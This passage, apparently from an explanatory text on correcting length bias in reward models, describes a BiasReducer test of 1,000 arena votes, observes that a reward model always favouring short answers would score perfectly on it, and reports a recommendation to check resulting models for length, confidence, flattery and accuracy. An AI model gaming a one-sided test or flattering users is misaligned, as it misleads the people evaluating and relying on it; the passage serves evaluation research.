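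Developers also need to check that they haven't replaced one bias with its opposite. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favours short answers would get a perfect score, so the test needs a matching set in which people chose the longer answer. Even then, it would cover only existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select from their answers, and measuring the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of the resulting answers.
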